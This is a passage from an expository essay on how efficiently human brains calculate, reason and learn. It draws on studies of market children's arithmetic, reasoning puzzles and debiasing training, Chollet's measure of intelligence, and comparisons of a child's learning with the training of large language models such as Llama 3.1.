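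That takes four multiplications and seven additions, and a mistake in any of these eleven steps makes the answer wrong. Someone who gets each step right 98% of the time will solve the whole problem correctly only about 80% of the time.

Multiplying 47 by 86 is much harder without paper. Just before multiplying four by eight, a person has to remember those two digits, the finished row 282, the 60 at the end of the new row and the carried 5, which makes eight digits to keep in their proper places. Most adults can repeat back about seven digits when they have nothing else to do. An easier way to do the problem mentally is to take 50 × 86, or 4,300, and subtract 3 × 86, or 258. This leaves only two intermediate results to remember, but it requires noticing that 47 is close to 50, which the school method does not.

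### A digit a second

Moravec tried to estimate how inefficiently the brain does arithmetic. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he wrote that a person calculating uses tens of billions of neurons to process about one digit a second. He then imagined rewiring the brain into ten billion arithmetic circuits, each doing a hundred calculations a second. Such a brain would do a trillion calculations a second, about a trillion times as many as a person ordinarily does. His earlier figures imply an even larger gap. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that imitating a whole brain would take a hundred trillion instructions per second, and that humans doing general calculation manage less than one instruction per second.

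The thought experiment probably assumes too few neurons per circuit. It allows only a few, while an electronic circuit that adds two decimal digits needs dozens of switches, and real neurons are noisy enough that some would have to serve as backup. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie also calculated in 2003 that the energy available for signalling allows only about one in a hundred cortical neurons to be highly active at the same time. *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1978) had based an earlier estimate on the assumption that every one of 40 billion neurons could change state every millisecond. Even if there were a thousand times fewer circuits and only a hundredth of them could run at once, the rewired brain would still do ten million calculations a second.

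Anders Sandberg, commenting on the 1998 essay, objected that the retina is too unusual to be the basis for an estimate of the whole brain. Moravec agreed that it is atypical but said he knew of no better tissue to use. Sandberg's own estimates made the brain ten to a hundred times more powerful than Moravec's did, which would make its use for arithmetic even less efficient. The exact figure is therefore unreliable, but it is hard to find assumptions under which people use their brains efficiently for arithmetic.

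"Waste" is a slightly unfair word, though, because the rewired brain could not see, talk or find its way home, and a real brain uses most of its tissue for such things even while calculating. In another essay, *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec argues that paperwork is tiring mainly because a clerk has to ignore the noise down the hall, the feel of the chair and his family worries, all of which would have been useful for his ancestors to notice. Suppressing these distractions takes more effort than doing the sum. He adds that the rest of the mind sometimes helps, as when someone doing a long division guesses the next digit from a sense of proportion, whereas old mechanical calculators had to subtract repeatedly.

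### Potatoes, onions and school sums

People can calculate well in one setting and badly in another, which suggests that learning arithmetic doesn't give them a general ability to handle numbers. In 1985 Terezinha Carraher and colleagues tested five children who sold food and other goods on the streets of Recife, in Brazil. The children got 98% of the sums right when a customer asked, but only 37% when given much the same sums without a story. Five children is a very small sample, but there is now a large study.

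*Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Researchers posing as customers bought awkward quantities of two goods. A typical order was 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram. The child had to work out the two prices (16 and 21 rupees), add them, and give change from a 200-rupee note. In Kolkata, at least 95% of 201 children got each transaction right by their second try, and most did the arithmetic in their heads. Only 32% of these children could divide a three-digit number by a single digit on a standard school test, and 54% could do two-digit subtraction. Only 3% solved a division problem when the researchers asked it aloud, so difficulty with reading does not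 explain the poor results.

Pupils who did not work in markets had the opposite strengths. In Delhi, 56% of these pupils could do the written division, compared with 15% of the working children. But only 10% of the pupils gave the right change in a pretend market when they had a time limit and no paper. On a word problem about a boy who buys two vegetables, 36% of the working children and 1% of the pupils got the answer right at the first attempt. The pupils' own methods were extremely slow. Many worked out 24 × 8 by writing down eight 24s and adding them, or by making tally marks. The working children were more likely to round and adjust, for example by turning 11 × 43 into 10 × 43 plus 43.

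The researchers checked several other explanations. Paying children for correct answers made no detectable difference, and neither did hints. Encouragement made the working children less stressed but no better at subtraction.

Still, in the largest contrasts, the sums differ as well as the settings. A seller can give change by counting up from 37 to 200, without borrowing from the tens column, and may seldom need to divide at all. When Banerjee and colleagues gave children the same additions and multiplications with and without a concrete context, working children got 72% right with it and 64% without, while pupils got 73% and 78%. These differences are real but far smaller than the headline ones. The pupils could also solve hypothetical market problems 96% of the time when they had paper and as long as they liked, but they lacked a method fast enough to use at a stall.

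So each group had learned methods for particular operations, and these carried over poorly to problems that needed other methods. Smaller studies suggest the same. *Does Multi-Component Strategy Training Improve Calculation Fluency Among Poor Performing Elementary School Children?* reports that teaching struggling pupils better ways to add did not make them faster at subtracting. Within arithmetic, a pocket calculator is far more general, since it works the same way whether 37 is an amount in rupees or just a number. But the children's skills may be narrow as much because of the teaching as because of the brain. Banerjee and colleagues blame schools for not connecting formal methods to intuitive ones, and children who had learned both together might do better.

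### How far arithmetic supports the argument

Step 1 is stronger for arithmetic than for reading. Reading depends on speech, which children pick up without lessons, whereas arithmetic depends on counting, which itself takes them a year or more to learn. Adults who never learn a counting system do not invent an adequate one by themselves.

Step 2 holds for most people, but it depends on the training. Half of Indian pupils in their last two years of school could not divide a three-digit number by a single digit in 2023, according to figures that Banerjee and colleagues cite. Children who work in markets, however, are quick and accurate at the sums they practise, as are children who learn to calculate by picturing the beads of an abacus. In *Abacus Training Affects Math and Task Switching Abilities and Modulates Their Relationships*, Chinese children with this training scored 7 points above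 their classmates in arithmetic in second grade and 16 points above in fourth. They had extra practice as well as a different method, so we can't tell from the study which helped more. Either way, ordinary lessons leave a good deal of room for improvement before the brain itself becomes the limit, though no amount of practice makes anyone nearly as good at arithmetic as a cheap calculator.

For calculation, step 3 is almost certainly right, and the difficulty lies in the brain rather than in the task. Blaise Pascal built a machine in the 1640s that could add with a few cogwheels, so addition can't be near the limit of what intelligence can achieve. This argument doesn't extend to mathematics as a whole, because the first machine that could prove a theorem came about three centuries later.

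## How far can training make people rational?

In daily life, people are rarely told which rule to apply, as a pupil is when asked to multiply 47 by 86. A juror, or a patient with a test result, has to notice that a rule of logic or probability applies before following it. Many psychologists think people are bad at noticing this, even after years of education. If they are right, reasoning by explicit rules supports the argument from training better than reading does, and it is also closer to what most people mean by intelligence.

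### Rational by what standard?

Calling someone rational can mean that their beliefs fit the evidence, that their actions serve their goals, or that they are skilled with the formal rules of logic, probability and decision theory. A person can have any one of these without the others. A gambler may know the exact odds at roulette and still bet the rent money, and a hunter who has never heard of probability theory may work out where an antelope went from a few broken stems. The same kind of rationality can also vary by subject. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) points out that weather forecasters judge the chance of rain well but are overconfident on general knowledge questions.

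Psychologists mostly test skill with formal rules, because such tests are the easiest to mark. In *Correlations of cognitive reflection with judgments and choices*, Campitelli and Labollita (2010) distinguish coherence from correspondence. Judgements are coherent if they agree with one another and with the formal rules, and they correspond if they agree with the world. If a football fan gives his team a 90% chance of winning each match and a 10% chance of not winning, his judgements are coherent however often the team loses.

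The claim that people are only "modestly rational" after training has no definite meaning without a normative standard, a rule for judging answers right or wrong. Cosmides and Tooby (1996) note that there is no single calculus of probability. Bayes's theorem and the Neyman-Pearson theory of statistical decisions, for example, make different assumptions and suit different problems, so a person who breaks one set of rules may be following another. This is a good reason to be careful with the word "error", although some answers are wrong by every available standard.

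### Puzzles that most people get wrong

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best-known test in the 1960s. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People must say which cards they need to turn over to check the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 4 on the other. Most choose the A, alone or with the 4. The right answer is the A and the 7, because an A on the back of the 7 would break the rule. The 4 doesn't matter, since the rule allows any letter to have a 4 on the back.

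People do much better when checking whether someone has obeyed a rule. Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett's *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* describes a version with sales receipts, in which every receipt for more than $20 must have a signature on the back. People readily see that they have to check the large receipts and the unsigned ones, which is logically the same as choosing the A and the 7.

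This might be only because receipts are familiar. To find out, Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak tested an unfamiliar, abstract rule that anyone taking action A must first satisfy precondition P. About 60% of people solved this version, compared with 20% for the original cards. People therefore seem to have a fairly general way of thinking about permission that happens to give the logician's answer but doesn't come to mind when the rule is about letters and numbers. Leda Cosmides has argued instead that people evolved to be good at catching cheats, and psychologists still disagree about which explanation is right.

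Even in the version with letters and numbers, choosing the A and the 4 is sensible by a rival standard of reasoning. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued that people treat the cards as a sample from a larger world and pick the ones likely to be most informative. Similarly, someone who wants to know whether all ravens are black should look at ravens, and perhaps at black things, before searching through the countless things that are not black. This explains why the mistake comes so naturally. It is still a mistake, because the question is only about the four cards, and the 7 can break the rule while the 4 cannot.

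The Cognitive Reflection Test catches people who accept the first answer that occurs to them. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, introduced its three questions:

- A bat and ball together cost $1.10, and the bat is a dollar dearer than the ball. What does the ball cost?
- Five machines make five widgets in five minutes. How long do 100 machines need for 100 widgets?
- A patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48. When did it cover half?

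The correct answers are 5 cents, 5 minutes and 47 days, but the ones that first come to mind are 10 cents, 100 minutes and 24 days. The 3,428 people tested, most of them American university students, averaged 1.24 out of 3, and a third got none right. The best group, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, averaged 2.18, but fewer than half of them answered all three correctly.

The algebra isn't the main obstacle. People do better on a similar question about a banana and a bagel that together cost 37 cents, where the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, because no tempting answer comes to mind and they have to work it out. However, Sinayev and Peters (2015), in *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making*, point out that the test also requires numerical ability, so it is unclear how much of a low score reflects a failure to stop and think.

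People who scored higher on the puzzles also tended to make better choices on a question about money, though high scores did not guarantee good choices. Frederick asked people whether they would rather have $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month. Taking the smaller sum makes sense only for someone who discounts the future at 280% a year. Among people who scored zero, 65% took the smaller sum, compared with 40% of those with perfect scores.

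Base-rate neglect means ignoring how common something is to begin with. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School about a disease that one person in a thousand has. A test for it wrongly comes out positive in 5% of healthy people. They had to say how likely a person with a positive result was to have the disease, knowing nothing else about the person. The commonest answer was 95%. If the test never misses a real case, Bayes's theorem gives

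$$P(\text{disease}\mid\text{positive}) = \frac{1 \times 0.001}{1 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.02$$

or about 2%. It is easier to see this by counting people. Of every thousand, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the other 999 test positive as well. So only about one positive result in 51 is genuine. A statistician of the Neyman-Pearson school might refuse to put a probability on one patient's having the disease, but would not endorse 95% either.

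Meder and Gigerenzer observe that researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from simple problems of this kind. Some think the mind roughly follows the laws of probability, and others think it was not built for them. Part of the disagreement comes from wording. When Cosmides and Tooby stated the disease question in counts of people, most of their students got it right. But Kaplan and Du made a similar change for students in a statistics class and found no effect.

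### What an hour of teaching can do

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested whether a short lesson in statistics improves people's reasoning. They asked 347 adults and high-school students about everyday situations. In one, a man named Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. People answer well if they point out that Keith has seen only a handful of plays.

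Some participants first had about 25 minutes of training in the law of large numbers, the rule that a larger random sample is a better guide to the whole population. They read an explanation, watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn and studied three worked examples. They then gave statistical answers to 64% of the problems, compared with 42% for people who had no training. Telling people the rule in a single sentence made no detectable difference.

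Some of these statistical answers were muddled. If we count only the good ones, training raised the share from about 23% to about 46%, which is still less than half.

The lesson also carried over to new subjects. The worked examples dealt with measurable things such as sports results, but people improved just as much on problems about gambling and choosing a college. By contrast, the arithmetic that the children used in Indian markets carried over poorly to school problems. Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) suggest in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* that people already have rough versions of statistical rules, so a teacher only has to sharpen them. But the test was easy, because it came straight after the lesson and Fong and colleagues had chosen only problems that some untrained people could already solve.

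Morewedge and colleagues followed people for longer. In their first experiment, 243 people either played a computer game for about an hour or watched a half-hour video. Both taught them about three biases, including confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already thinks. Players searched for a missing neighbour and learned after each level how biased their decisions had been. A second experiment covered three other biases, including anchoring, the tendency to stick too close to the first number one hears.

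Psychologists often report the effect of training as Cohen's *d*, the difference in scores measured in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of *d* = 1 moves an average person to a level that only 16% of the original group had reached.

| Training | Straight afterwards | 2 or 3 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 1.68 | 1.11 |
| Video, first experiment | 0.69 | 0.66 |
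| Game, second experiment | 1.74 | 1.16 |
| Video, second experiment | 1.75 | 1.07 |

These are large effects for so little teaching, but the experiments had no untrained group. The figures compare people with their own earlier scores, so they may include some benefit from taking the test again. About a fifth of the participants did not complete the later test. The game usually reduced bias more than the video did, but people who had watched the video were better at recognising and naming biases straight afterwards, so knowing what confirmation bias is and avoiding it are partly separate skills.

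The Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions* describes a field experiment that addressed a common objection, that people do well on tests about bias because they know what is being tested. Students in professional graduate programmes had to decide whether a racing team should compete. The story in the case encouraged them to say yes, but the data showed that the engine would almost certainly fail. Nobody told the students that the exercise was connected to the training game, which some of them had already played. Those who had played it were 29% less likely to choose to race than those who had not.

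Forecasting is a better test of whether training makes beliefs more accurate, because forecasts can be checked against what happens. Between 2011 and 2015 a university team, the Good Judgment Project, competed in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Each year its volunteers estimated probabilities for some of 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not. The training took less than an hour and covered common biases and how to start from a base rate, for instance by asking how often similar events have happened before.

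The researchers measured accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. Someone who gives a 70% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.3² + 0.3², or 0.18. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.5. Trained volunteers scored 6% to 12% better than untrained ones in each of the four years. The effect is modest, but it lasted through each nine-month tournament, and the questions were about real events and were not written to trick people. The volunteers were unusually keen and well educated, so the result may not apply to everyone.

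### What years of teaching can do

If an hour helps this much, years of study might help far more. In an essay in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Education and a Civil Society*, Nisbett discusses a woman who is usually disappointed when she returns to a restaurant where she had an excellent meal. One good explanation is that the first meal was so good partly by luck, so later ones will usually be worse. When Fong and colleagues asked about a similar case, 5% of college students without statistical training gave this kind of explanation, compared with 80% of scientists at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had doctorates.

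The scientists had taken many statistics courses, but they were also an able and selected group. Fong and colleagues obtained a fairer estimate from male students taking a single statistics course. They phoned some of them at the start of term and others at the end, pretending to run a survey about sport, and asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse in his second season. The share who mentioned luck or natural variation rose from 16% to 37%, so most students still did not give a statistical explanation after a full term of statistics. A question about batting averages showed a similar gain, and two other questions showed none.

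What people study also matters. Lehman and colleagues compared first-year and third-year graduate students at the University of Michigan, then tested the first-years again two years later. Training in psychology and medicine greatly improved reasoning about statistics and confounded causes, which is useful outside those fields. Psychology, medicine and law all improved reasoning about problems like Wason's. Chemistry had no effect on any of these kinds of reasoning. Slate Star Codex's *College And Critical Thinking* (2015) raises the problem that students in studies of education get older as well as better taught. The chemistry students also got older but did not improve, which suggests that age alone does not explain the other students' gains.

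A later study by Lehman and Nisbett found similar specialisation among undergraduates. Studying social science greatly improved statistical reasoning, while studying natural science or the humanities improved conditional logic. Studying logic itself, however, seems to help little. Lehman and colleagues report that neither an intensive lesson on conditional rules nor a whole course in logic improved performance on Wason's task, whereas a brief lesson about obligations did. Much of people's long training in formal reasoning may therefore be of the wrong kind.

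A well-designed course can do much better. Bishop, Feltz and Conway (2026), in *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases*, studied 397 undergraduates, some taking a semester-long critical thinking class and the rest taking other philosophy classes. The teacher introduced each rule with a case so easy that nobody disagreed, such as someone who eats a chocolate bar one day, gets spots the next and blames the chocolate. Students then spent the rest of the semester practising spotting the same rule in harder cases, such as an argument about capital punishment. Four of the five target biases fell by more than 0.8 standard deviations relative to the other students, and the improvement was still present on new questions 16 months later. The fifth, the gambler's fallacy, did not fall. The students had chosen their own classes, so some of the difference may reflect who enrolled.

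For comparison, Bishop and colleagues put the usual effect of successful training at about half a standard deviation, measured within a few weeks. A semester's practice seems to improve how long the effect lasts more than how large it is, since Morewedge's hour-long game had larger effects at two months. This comparison is rough because the two studies tested different biases on different scales.

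"Massive training" is therefore a misleading description of what people need. Learning to read properly takes well over a thousand hours, but a person can learn the law of large numbers in half an hour and use it on problems the teacher never mentioned. Learning to notice when it applies, without being prompted, takes years, and even specialists still miss cases. Morewedge and colleagues cite earlier studies in which doctors, like patients, changed their preferred treatment when the same figures were presented as survival rates or death rates, and philosophers trained in logic judged similar moral dilemmas inconsistently. Step 2 of the argument from training is closer to the truth for this kind of reasoning than for reading.

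### Bears in the far north

All these students had been to school, so none of the experiments shows how people reason without it. To find out, the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria interviewed villagers in Central Asia in 1931 and 1932, many of them Uzbek farmers who could not read. He told them that all bears in the far north are white and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north, then asked what colour the bears there are. One man replied that he had seen only black bears, and that each place has its own animals. Villagers with even a little schooling usually answered that the bears were white. Luria, who published the work only in the 1970s, concluded that literacy and modern life had changed the way people think.

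His evidence can't show which part of modern life was responsible, because the villagers who could read had usually been to school as well, and many had worked on the new collective farms. Sylvia Scribner and Michael Cole found a better test case in the Vai of Liberia, who have their own script. The Vai learn it from friends and relatives rather than at school, and use it for letters and accounts. Some also learned to read Arabic to study the Quran, and some went to schools that taught in English.

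In their 1981 book, Scribner and Cole reported that people who could read only Vai did no better on syllogisms than people who could not read. People who had been to school did better, especially at explaining their answers. Literacy helped with tasks close to its everyday use, such as giving clear instructions to someone who was not present. So the general effect that Luria attributed to reading and modern life seems to come largely from schooling.

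Later critics doubted that Luria's farmers lacked logic. One villager told him that people there speak only of what they have seen. If the villager had never seen the bears of Novaya Zemlya, it follows logically from his own premise that he should not speak of them. The farmers also had good reason not to make unsupported claims to visitors connected with the Soviet government, which was then taking over the region's farms.

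In 2005 Maria Dias and colleagues supported this criticism with an experiment. They found that unschooled adults in Brazil reasoned from unfamiliar premises much more often when the experimenter set the story on another planet, where personal experience was obviously no help. The adults had apparently lacked the convention that a listener should accept premises for the sake of argument. Schools teach this convention all the time, for example through mathematics word problems, which pupils can solve only if they accept the made-up situation.

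This weakens step 1. People need schooling to pass written tests of logic, but part of what they learn is how to take the test. Inexperience with tests doesn't explain the failures on the bat and ball or the disease question, though, because the people who failed those had spent most of their lives in education.

### Rules of thumb that fit the world

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer thinks researchers are wrong to judge rules of thumb by whether they follow the laws of probability. He considers a rule good if it works in the surroundings where people use it. In the 1990s he and Daniel Goldstein asked students in Chicago and a group of German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 62% of the Chicago students correctly chose San Diego, compared with all of the German students. Most of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, and cities that foreigners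 have heard of are usually larger.

Using less information can help even when more is available. In 1999 Jean Czerlinski and colleagues compared multiple regression, which weighs every clue, with a rule that uses only the best clue that distinguishes two options. They tested both on 20 practical problems, such as predicting which of two schools had the higher dropout rate. Regression did slightly better on the cases used for training, but on new cases the simple rule was right 71% of the time, compared with 68% for regression. With few examples, a complicated method fits chance features of the data that don't recur in new cases.

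These results show that departing from a textbook method doesn't always make people worse off. They also suggest that in some settings a brain using a simple rule does nearly as well as any mind could with the same information. But a machine can use the simple rule too, and it can switch to regression once it has enough data. A rule that works in one environment may also do badly in another. In a supermarket, for example, choosing a familiar brand can mean choosing one that is heavily advertised. So Gigerenzer defends people against the claim that they are stupid, but he gives no reason to think the brain is the limit of what intelligence can achieve.

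### Making the most of a limited brain

Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths made a different defence in 2020. Thinking takes time and effort, so a sensible thinker should stop when more thought isn't worth the time and effort it takes. They call this resource rationality, which means making the best use of limited time, memory and computation.

Anchoring is a good example. Suppose someone starts an estimate from a number that is 20 too low and adjusts it in steps that each halve the remaining error. She loses one point for each unit of error and two points for each step. The first three steps are worth taking, because they reduce the error to 10, then 5, then 2.5. A fourth would save only 1.25 points and lose her two, so she should stop. Her answer is still too close to the number she started from, and a psychologist would record a bias, although she could not have done better under these penalties.

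Now suppose her brain worked faster, so that each step lost her only half a point. She would take two more steps and stop with an error of about 0.6. By this reasoning, the right amount of bias depends on how much is lost by thinking longer, and a machine with faster parts or more memory loses less. Resource rationality can therefore imply that better minds are possible even if people make the best use of the brains they have.

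People also probably don't make the best use of their limited mental resources. Playing a computer game for an hour reduced players' bias for months without giving them bigger brains, which suggests that they had been using their brains less well than they could. Someone who disagrees could reply that the players now think for longer, or that learning better habits takes a lot of time and effort. But unless someone measures this time and effort independently, almost any mistake could count as the best use of limited resources.

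### A standard that nobody can meet

The usual ideal for belief is to update every opinion by Bayes's theorem, as in the disease example, which had only one disease and one test. A doctor who considers 30 possible conditions and symptoms, each present or absent, faces 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion. With 300 there are about 10⁹⁰, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Programmers can often avoid listing every combination, because most symptoms have little to do with one another. But in 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact Bayesian inference in networks of related facts is, in general, NP-hard. Computer scientists strongly suspect that no efficient method can solve every problem in this class. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved much the same for approximate answers with a guaranteed accuracy.

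If that suspicion is right, no brain or computer of any realistic size can be a perfect Bayesian about everything. This matters for step 4 because even the best possible mind would then fall short of the Bayesian ideal, so we can't use people's distance from that ideal to judge how far they are from the best possible mind. An argument that brains are far from the limit needs to compare them with something that could be built.

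But the proofs concern the worst cases. The disease question takes two multiplications, an addition and a division. A pocket calculator or a current language model can do that, so complexity theory doesn't explain why doctors answered 95%.

### Reasoning in company

The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that reasoning evolved for arguing with other people, and that psychologists have misunderstood its purpose. Someone who wants to persuade others needs reasons for her own side, so she should be expected to show confirmation bias when she thinks alone. Listeners don't want to be misled, so they should be good at finding flaws in her arguments. On this account, testing people alone takes reasoning out of its natural setting.

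The best evidence for this comes from Wason's task. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the version with letters and numbers to college students who had not been trained for it. Only 9% of those who worked alone solved it, but 15 out of 20 groups of five or six did. If one student in eleven can solve the task alone, only about 40% of groups that size would contain a student who could solve it and convince the rest. So unless the groups happened to be unusually able, some must have found the answer by arguing about it.

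Groups also helped in forecasting, where one member can't prove the answer to the others. Mellers (2014) reports that volunteers in the Good Judgment Project made more accurate forecasts when they worked in teams, and that grouping the best forecasters together helped as well.

Mercier and Sperber's theory explains the failures of lone reasoners better than the other defences do, because it predicts where people will succeed. But it attributes that success to the group rather than to the individual brain. If five people talking together can solve a problem that one person usually cannot, then a single brain is not the upper limit of intelligence, even among systems made entirely of people.

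## Does needing long training make the brain a poor learner?

A pupil who takes years to master long division may be a poor learner, or she may be a good learner who started with nothing useful. Step 3 of the argument from training doesn't distinguish between these cases. According to that step, long training is needed because of the brain rather than the task, since brains evolved for other work. But someone who learns a skill that evolution didn't prepare her for may be a better learner than someone born with part of it. To judge how well brains learn, we have to know what they started with, how much experience they had, and how good they became.

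### Why learning can be slow

Some tasks take every learner a long time. A lock with a three-digit code has a thousand combinations, and each wrong guess rules out only one of them, so even a genius needs about 500 tries on average.

In other cases, training takes a long time because the learner is weak. A program that only stores answers would need to store all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers to answer every such question. A pupil who has followed a few dozen examples can attempt them all, though she will make some mistakes.

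A good learner can also be slow because it lacks a useful prior, which is what a learner brings to a task before any experience of it. In 2018 Rachit Dubey and colleagues had people play a simple video game with ladders and spikes, which took about two minutes. Other people took more than 20 minutes to play a version with the same rules, drawn so that the objects no longer looked like anything familiar or stood out from the background. The second group was presumably no worse at learning, but they couldn't use what they already knew about ladders and spikes.

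Finally, people may need long training because the teaching is poor. A whole course in logic did not improve students' performance on Wason's card task, but a brief lesson about obligations did.

Arithmetic is not inherently hard, since a few cogwheels can add. Better teaching would clearly help, and the remaining explanations for the long training are weak learning and missing priors. Weak learning would be a serious defect in a mind, whereas a brain that only lacks priors for arithmetic is more like a capable learner facing an unfamiliar kind of task.

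### Skill relative to what went into it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed a way to take these things into account. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in prior knowledge or by training on large amounts of data. IBM's engineers built knowledge of chess into Deep Blue. OpenAI's program Five trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Yet it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its opening to the public.

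Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns priors and experience into skill at tasks it didn't know in advance. His full definition uses the mathematics of program length, but in simplified form each task contributes

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and a learner's intelligence is the average over many tasks, weighted by how much we care about each. Difficulty here means how far the test differs from the practice. It is zero if the simplest program that handled the practice perfectly would also pass the test. Priors include only built-in information that is relevant to the task, and experience includes only relevant information that is new to the learner. Rereading a page that she has already absorbed doesn't count against her.

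Suppose a program and a person take up the same new game. In made-up units, the program starts with relevant knowledge of 10, practises for 990 and reaches a skill of 90. The person starts with 50, practises for 50 and reaches 60. If the difficulty is 1 for both, Chollet's measure is skill divided by the sum of knowledge and practice. The program scores 90/1,000, or 0.09, and the person scores 60/100, or 0.6, so the person counts as nearly seven times as intelligent despite playing worse.

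The result depends heavily on the 50 units of prior knowledge. If evolution had given the person 1,000 units of help with this game, she would score 60/1,050, or about 0.06, and the program would be ahead again. Chollet argues that inborn knowledge, such as the expectation that objects don't vanish, belongs in the denominator, but inborn ways of learning don't, because they are what he wants to measure. He admits that the boundary between the two is blurred.

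Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. It also doesn't capture everything people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that the ordinary idea reduces to it. For example, a sixty-year-old surgeon may learn new techniques more slowly than her students and still be the one you want to operate. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only correct one. He also sees no reason to assume that human efficiency is an upper bound, so even if people score higher than every machine, that wouldn't show that the brain is the limit.

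### A childhood and a training run

We cannot get the exact measure, but we can compare rough quantities. I will not use the newest models to represent the machine, because their makers publish little about how they trained them.

 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large language model from 2024, is more useful here because Meta disclosed most of the figures.

In a 2017 study by Jill Gilkerson and colleagues, American children under four wore small recorders all day. Adults near them spoke about 12,300 words in a twelve-hour day. At that rate, a child has heard about 54 million words by her twelfth birthday. Llama trained on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A token averages roughly three-quarters of an English word, so Llama's training text contained about 11 trillion words, or 200,000 times as many as the child heard. In 2023 the psychologist Michael Frank put the usual gap at a factor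 of roughly 10,000 to 100,000, but training sets have kept growing. Alibaba reported 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

The usual source for estimates of the brain's computation is a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to do what a brain does. His estimates from the brain's known mechanisms mostly ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second a brain performs about 6 × 10²³ operations by adulthood. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing in AI, estimates that Llama's training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or nearly 70 times as many. By its estimates, training GPT-3 took about half the brain's total, and training xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, took nearly 900 times the brain's total.

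A brain runs on about 20 watts. Over 18 years it uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours, a little more than the electricity a typical British home uses in a year. Meta reported using 30.8 million hours of chip time to train Llama, on chips rated at 700 watts, which comes to about 21,600 megawatt-hours.

| | One person | Llama 3.1 405B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 54 million (to age 12) | 11 trillion | 200,000 |
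| Operations | 6 × 10²³ (to age 18) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 70 |
| Energy | 3.2 MWh (to age 18) | 21,600 MWh | 7,000 |

The brain does better in every row, but the second row is almost useless as evidence. A childhood takes more computation than Llama's training did if the true figure is at the top of Carlsmith's range, but Llama used almost 7,000 times as much if it is at the bottom. The estimate also covers everything the brain does, including seeing and controlling breathing, and nobody knows what share of that computation goes into learning.

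The energy figures are firmer but incomplete. Llama's total omits cooling and the manufacture of the chips. The child's omits the rest of her body and her teachers, and a young child's brain uses more energy than an adult's. More importantly, Meta had to train Llama only once and can copy it using almost no energy, whereas every child has to learn from scratch. Divided among 7,000 copies, the energy used to train Llama is about one childhood's worth per copy, although running the copies takes additional energy.

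The row on words has the largest ratio and is the easiest to misread. It leaves out what children see, touch and read, and it compares learners that end up with different abilities. A twelve-year-old can hold a sensible conversation, but unlike Llama, she can't draft a contract or discuss enzymes in Portuguese. Llama's training continued after its grammar reached the level of a twelve-year-old's, so the ratio doesn't show how many words it needed to reach that level.

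### Learning language from a child's share of words

The annual BabyLM Challenge addresses that last problem. As *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) explains, teams have competed since 2023 to train language models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million in a harder version. Many of the tests concern grammar. For example, a model might have to assign a higher probability to "the keys to the cabinet are rusty" than to the same sentence with "is".

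The results suggest that machines need far less text to learn grammar than Llama's 11 trillion words. In 2023 the organisers reported that the winning models, which used an improved design, did better on their tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Many teams tried giving their models simple text first and harder text later, as a parent might, but this mostly failed. The 2024 winner learned both by predicting the next word and by filling in missing words. Across that year's entries, models that used more computation tended to score higher, so a learner can partly make up for a shortage of words by doing more computation on each one. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for 2026 in English, Dutch and Chinese.

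These models are still not much like children. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) notes that only 39% of the text in the first competition was suited to a child's development, and much of the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. The winning models went through their text many times, while a child hears most sentences once. Choosing the grammatical sentence also requires much less ability than holding a conversation.

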